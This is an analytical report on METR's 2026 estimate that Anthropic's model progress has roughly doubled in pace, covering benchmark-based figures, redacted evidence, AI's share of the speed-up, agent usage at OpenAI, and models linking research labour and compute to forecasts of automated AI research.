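METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time researchers, worked from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

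The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. For unreleased models, the comparison uses the date most employees got access instead of a launch date.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
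| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on what METR assumes about the spread of task difficulty, and most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are close to saturation, so they are becoming less useful for comparing the newest models.

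Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump with Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump less plausible, so the acceleration looks more lasting.

Even an exact figure of 2 would not establish compounding, because a company could double its pace once and then stay there. If gains lead to further gains, AI should raise the pace again, and a comparison of two periods can't show that.

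### The evidence outsiders cannot see

METR based its overall judgement on more than AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

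Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This conclusion is almost impossible to assess from outside because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The redacted evidence may well be stronger than the published evidence, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR itself notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

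The investigation also had some smaller weaknesses. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Not everyone on the team agreed with the final estimate.

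Anthropic's public and private estimates had already differed in August. Its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

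### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is working at 1.9 times its old pace, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would still be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

The interviews suggest how AI could help without doing research on its own. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more ideas. Another named hiring as probably the largest factor. METR reports that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life".

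METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. But companies also use computing power for the smaller experiments that test ideas before a full training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. On that assumption, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below 50%. Tadepalli uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

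software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tripling the rate of software progress takes about 7.4 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only three times as much of each if labour and compute grow together. Labour then accounts for 55% of the increase on a log scale. If AI and the compute bought to match it caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, labour would account for about 44% of the total acceleration.

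The argument relies on an incentive rather than a measurement of how much experiment compute Anthropic added. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how they allocate compute, and detailed figures would help settle this. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI also indirectly caused the part of the gain that came from the compute. But a company can't count on repeating that part, because it needs more chips each time.

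New training methods can also speed up progress, even if people invent them with no help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

None of these figures, including METR's 80%, isolates the contribution of tools that agents built. When a researcher tests an idea in an afternoon instead of two days, the time saved may come from a stronger model, a better harness, a script that an agent wrote, or a new colleague. The published assessment gives no acceleration figures for separate stages of model training or for tools. A company could learn more by giving the same research tasks to the old and new models, each with and without the agent-built tools.

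### Agent spending, code and output

Two months before METR's assessment, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked.

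These numbers measure agent use rather than useful output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full agent-workday. If each agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's total research labour would be 4.1 times that of its staff. At a tenth of the value, it would be 1.3 times as much, and directing the agents would leave staff less time for their own work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

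The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. This measure is closer to research output, but OpenAI's available compute had grown too, and the count doesn't show how many experiments led to a better model. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding its support sessions. This evidence is less direct but may be more informative, since staff presumably would not have asked for less help if the agents' answers were useless. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures because researchers will spend more of their time on the work that agents do least well.

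The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of output, because it can reach 100% while the amount of useful software stays the same. Growth in merged code is a better measure. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The conclusion assumes that the new lines are as useful and concise as the old ones, and others at METR disagree with it. In a model like Greenblatt's, if coding contributes a third of research output, eight times as much code would double the output (8^(1/3) = 2). If only half of that code were useful, output would rise by about 60%.

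Revenue is a less direct measure of research speed, and its growth can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing about 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up.

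### Why a doubled pace may need far more labour

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people judge such effects. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

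A large gain in labour could still be compatible with a doubled pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because they find better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. When algorithms supply a fraction *m* of the original progress, the required factor is

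*x* = 1 + 1/*m*

If algorithms produced half of the original progress, they now have to improve 3 times as fast. If they produced two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and only labour grows, labour has to grow by the square of the improvement in algorithms. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses an improvement of 2 to 3 times, which requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also exhausts the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates roughly 10 times as much, with wide uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the staff's 12.

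The agreement is weaker support than it looks. Cotra's range allows for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, but the calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If compute also tripled, tripling labour would be enough. A tenfold gain also implies, by Amdahl's law, that the tasks AI has not sped up used to take at most a tenth of researchers' working time. That is hard to reconcile with people still choosing the questions and judging the results, unless those activities used to take very little time.

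### Tests of whole research projects

Agents do less well when they have to carry out a whole research project themselves. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave them two research questions whose answers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look them up. The agents did all the engineering on both projects, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Those authors knew the questions well enough to notice subtle failures, although two projects are too few to give a reliable failure rate. The result is compatible with METR's, because agents can speed up a researcher's work without being able to do all of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Agents could therefore score well on them and still fail at projects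 like these.

AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini's training fit the same division, since a program can time a kernel and reject a slow one, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a research question was worth asking.

### From a measured pace to a date

Forecasting the date of a milestone requires the current pace of progress, the distance left, and an assumption about how the pace will change. Suppose AI that can replace the best human researchers is either six or 20 years away at the old pace. For each distance, the table gives the years remaining if the current pace holds and if it doubles every year.

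| Current pace | 6 years left, constant pace | 6 years left, doubling pace | 20 years left, constant pace | 20 years left, doubling pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 2.6 |

At a constant pace, the forecast date depends heavily on the distance and on METR's uncertainty. If the pace keeps doubling, every date falls within three and a half years. Most of the disagreement about dates therefore comes from the assumption about pace, which can't be tested with METR's data.

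Forecasts that extend the recent trend give early dates. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on how much AI contributes to its research. If the trend continues, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Cotra starts instead from METR's estimate, and a naive extrapolation from it implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is much sooner than most researchers outside the companies had projected.

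Older forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) gave later dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a combined estimate from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold that gave even odds of AGI by 2030. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another.

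The dates differ partly because they refer to different events. AI could automate one company's research long before it could do everything else. People also disagree about what AI's help with research means. *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, notes that some observers take this help as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary continuation of earlier software tools.

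Recent experience somewhat favours the shorter forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But Todd and Cotra both extrapolate from data on a single company, Anthropic, so both will be wrong in the same direction if its recent trend doesn't last.

### The assumptions that separate the forecasts

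Researchers disagree about the *returns to research effort*. If AI did all the research, software twice as good would provide twice as much research labour. In that case, if doubling cumulative research effort makes the software more than twice as good, *p* in the growth equation is above 1, and each doubling of software quality arrives sooner than the last. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but one year in which people still directed the research is weak evidence about a period in which they would not.

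The *need for experiments* could matter even more. In Greenblatt's and Cotra's equations, more labour can make up for scarce compute. If research instead needs labour and compute in nearly fixed proportions, extra labour soon stops helping. The table compares equal exponents with one version of this stricter assumption, in which *L* times as much labour multiplies progress by 2/(1 + 1/*L*). Both cases hold experiment compute constant.

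| Research labour | Pace if labour can replace compute | Pace if it mostly cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2 |

In the right-hand column, even a million perfect AI researchers could not make algorithms improve more than twice as fast as before. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 would rule out that column if experiment compute had only followed its old trend. If compute grew faster, as Tadepalli suggests, the figure is compatible with either column.

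Forethought sees limited compute and long training times as the two main obstacles to a software explosion. Training a new model can take months, which delays each round of improvement however quickly ideas arrive. Forethought thinks better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, and so shorten the delay. That workaround depends on finding the algorithms before compute runs short. OpenAI's experience shows that compute is easy to redirect between projects, though doing so doesn't increase the total. When new security rules restricted work on its Astra models in August, their compute for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed compute went to other models.

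Forecasts also depend on how much research work resists automation. If AI speeds up 95% of the work without limit and leaves 5% untouched, research as a whole can become at most 20 times faster. If it leaves 30% untouched, the limit is 3.3 times. High-level planning is still a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, and in the two projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, doing all the engineering was not enough to produce results that the original authors accepted. Forecasters who think more training of the current kind will teach the next models to do the work that resists automation will expect shorter timelines than those who think it requires a new method.

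Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating could rise for years while a few tasks stayed near zero. If every new model requires those tasks, their ratings will be a better guide to the date of full automation than the average.
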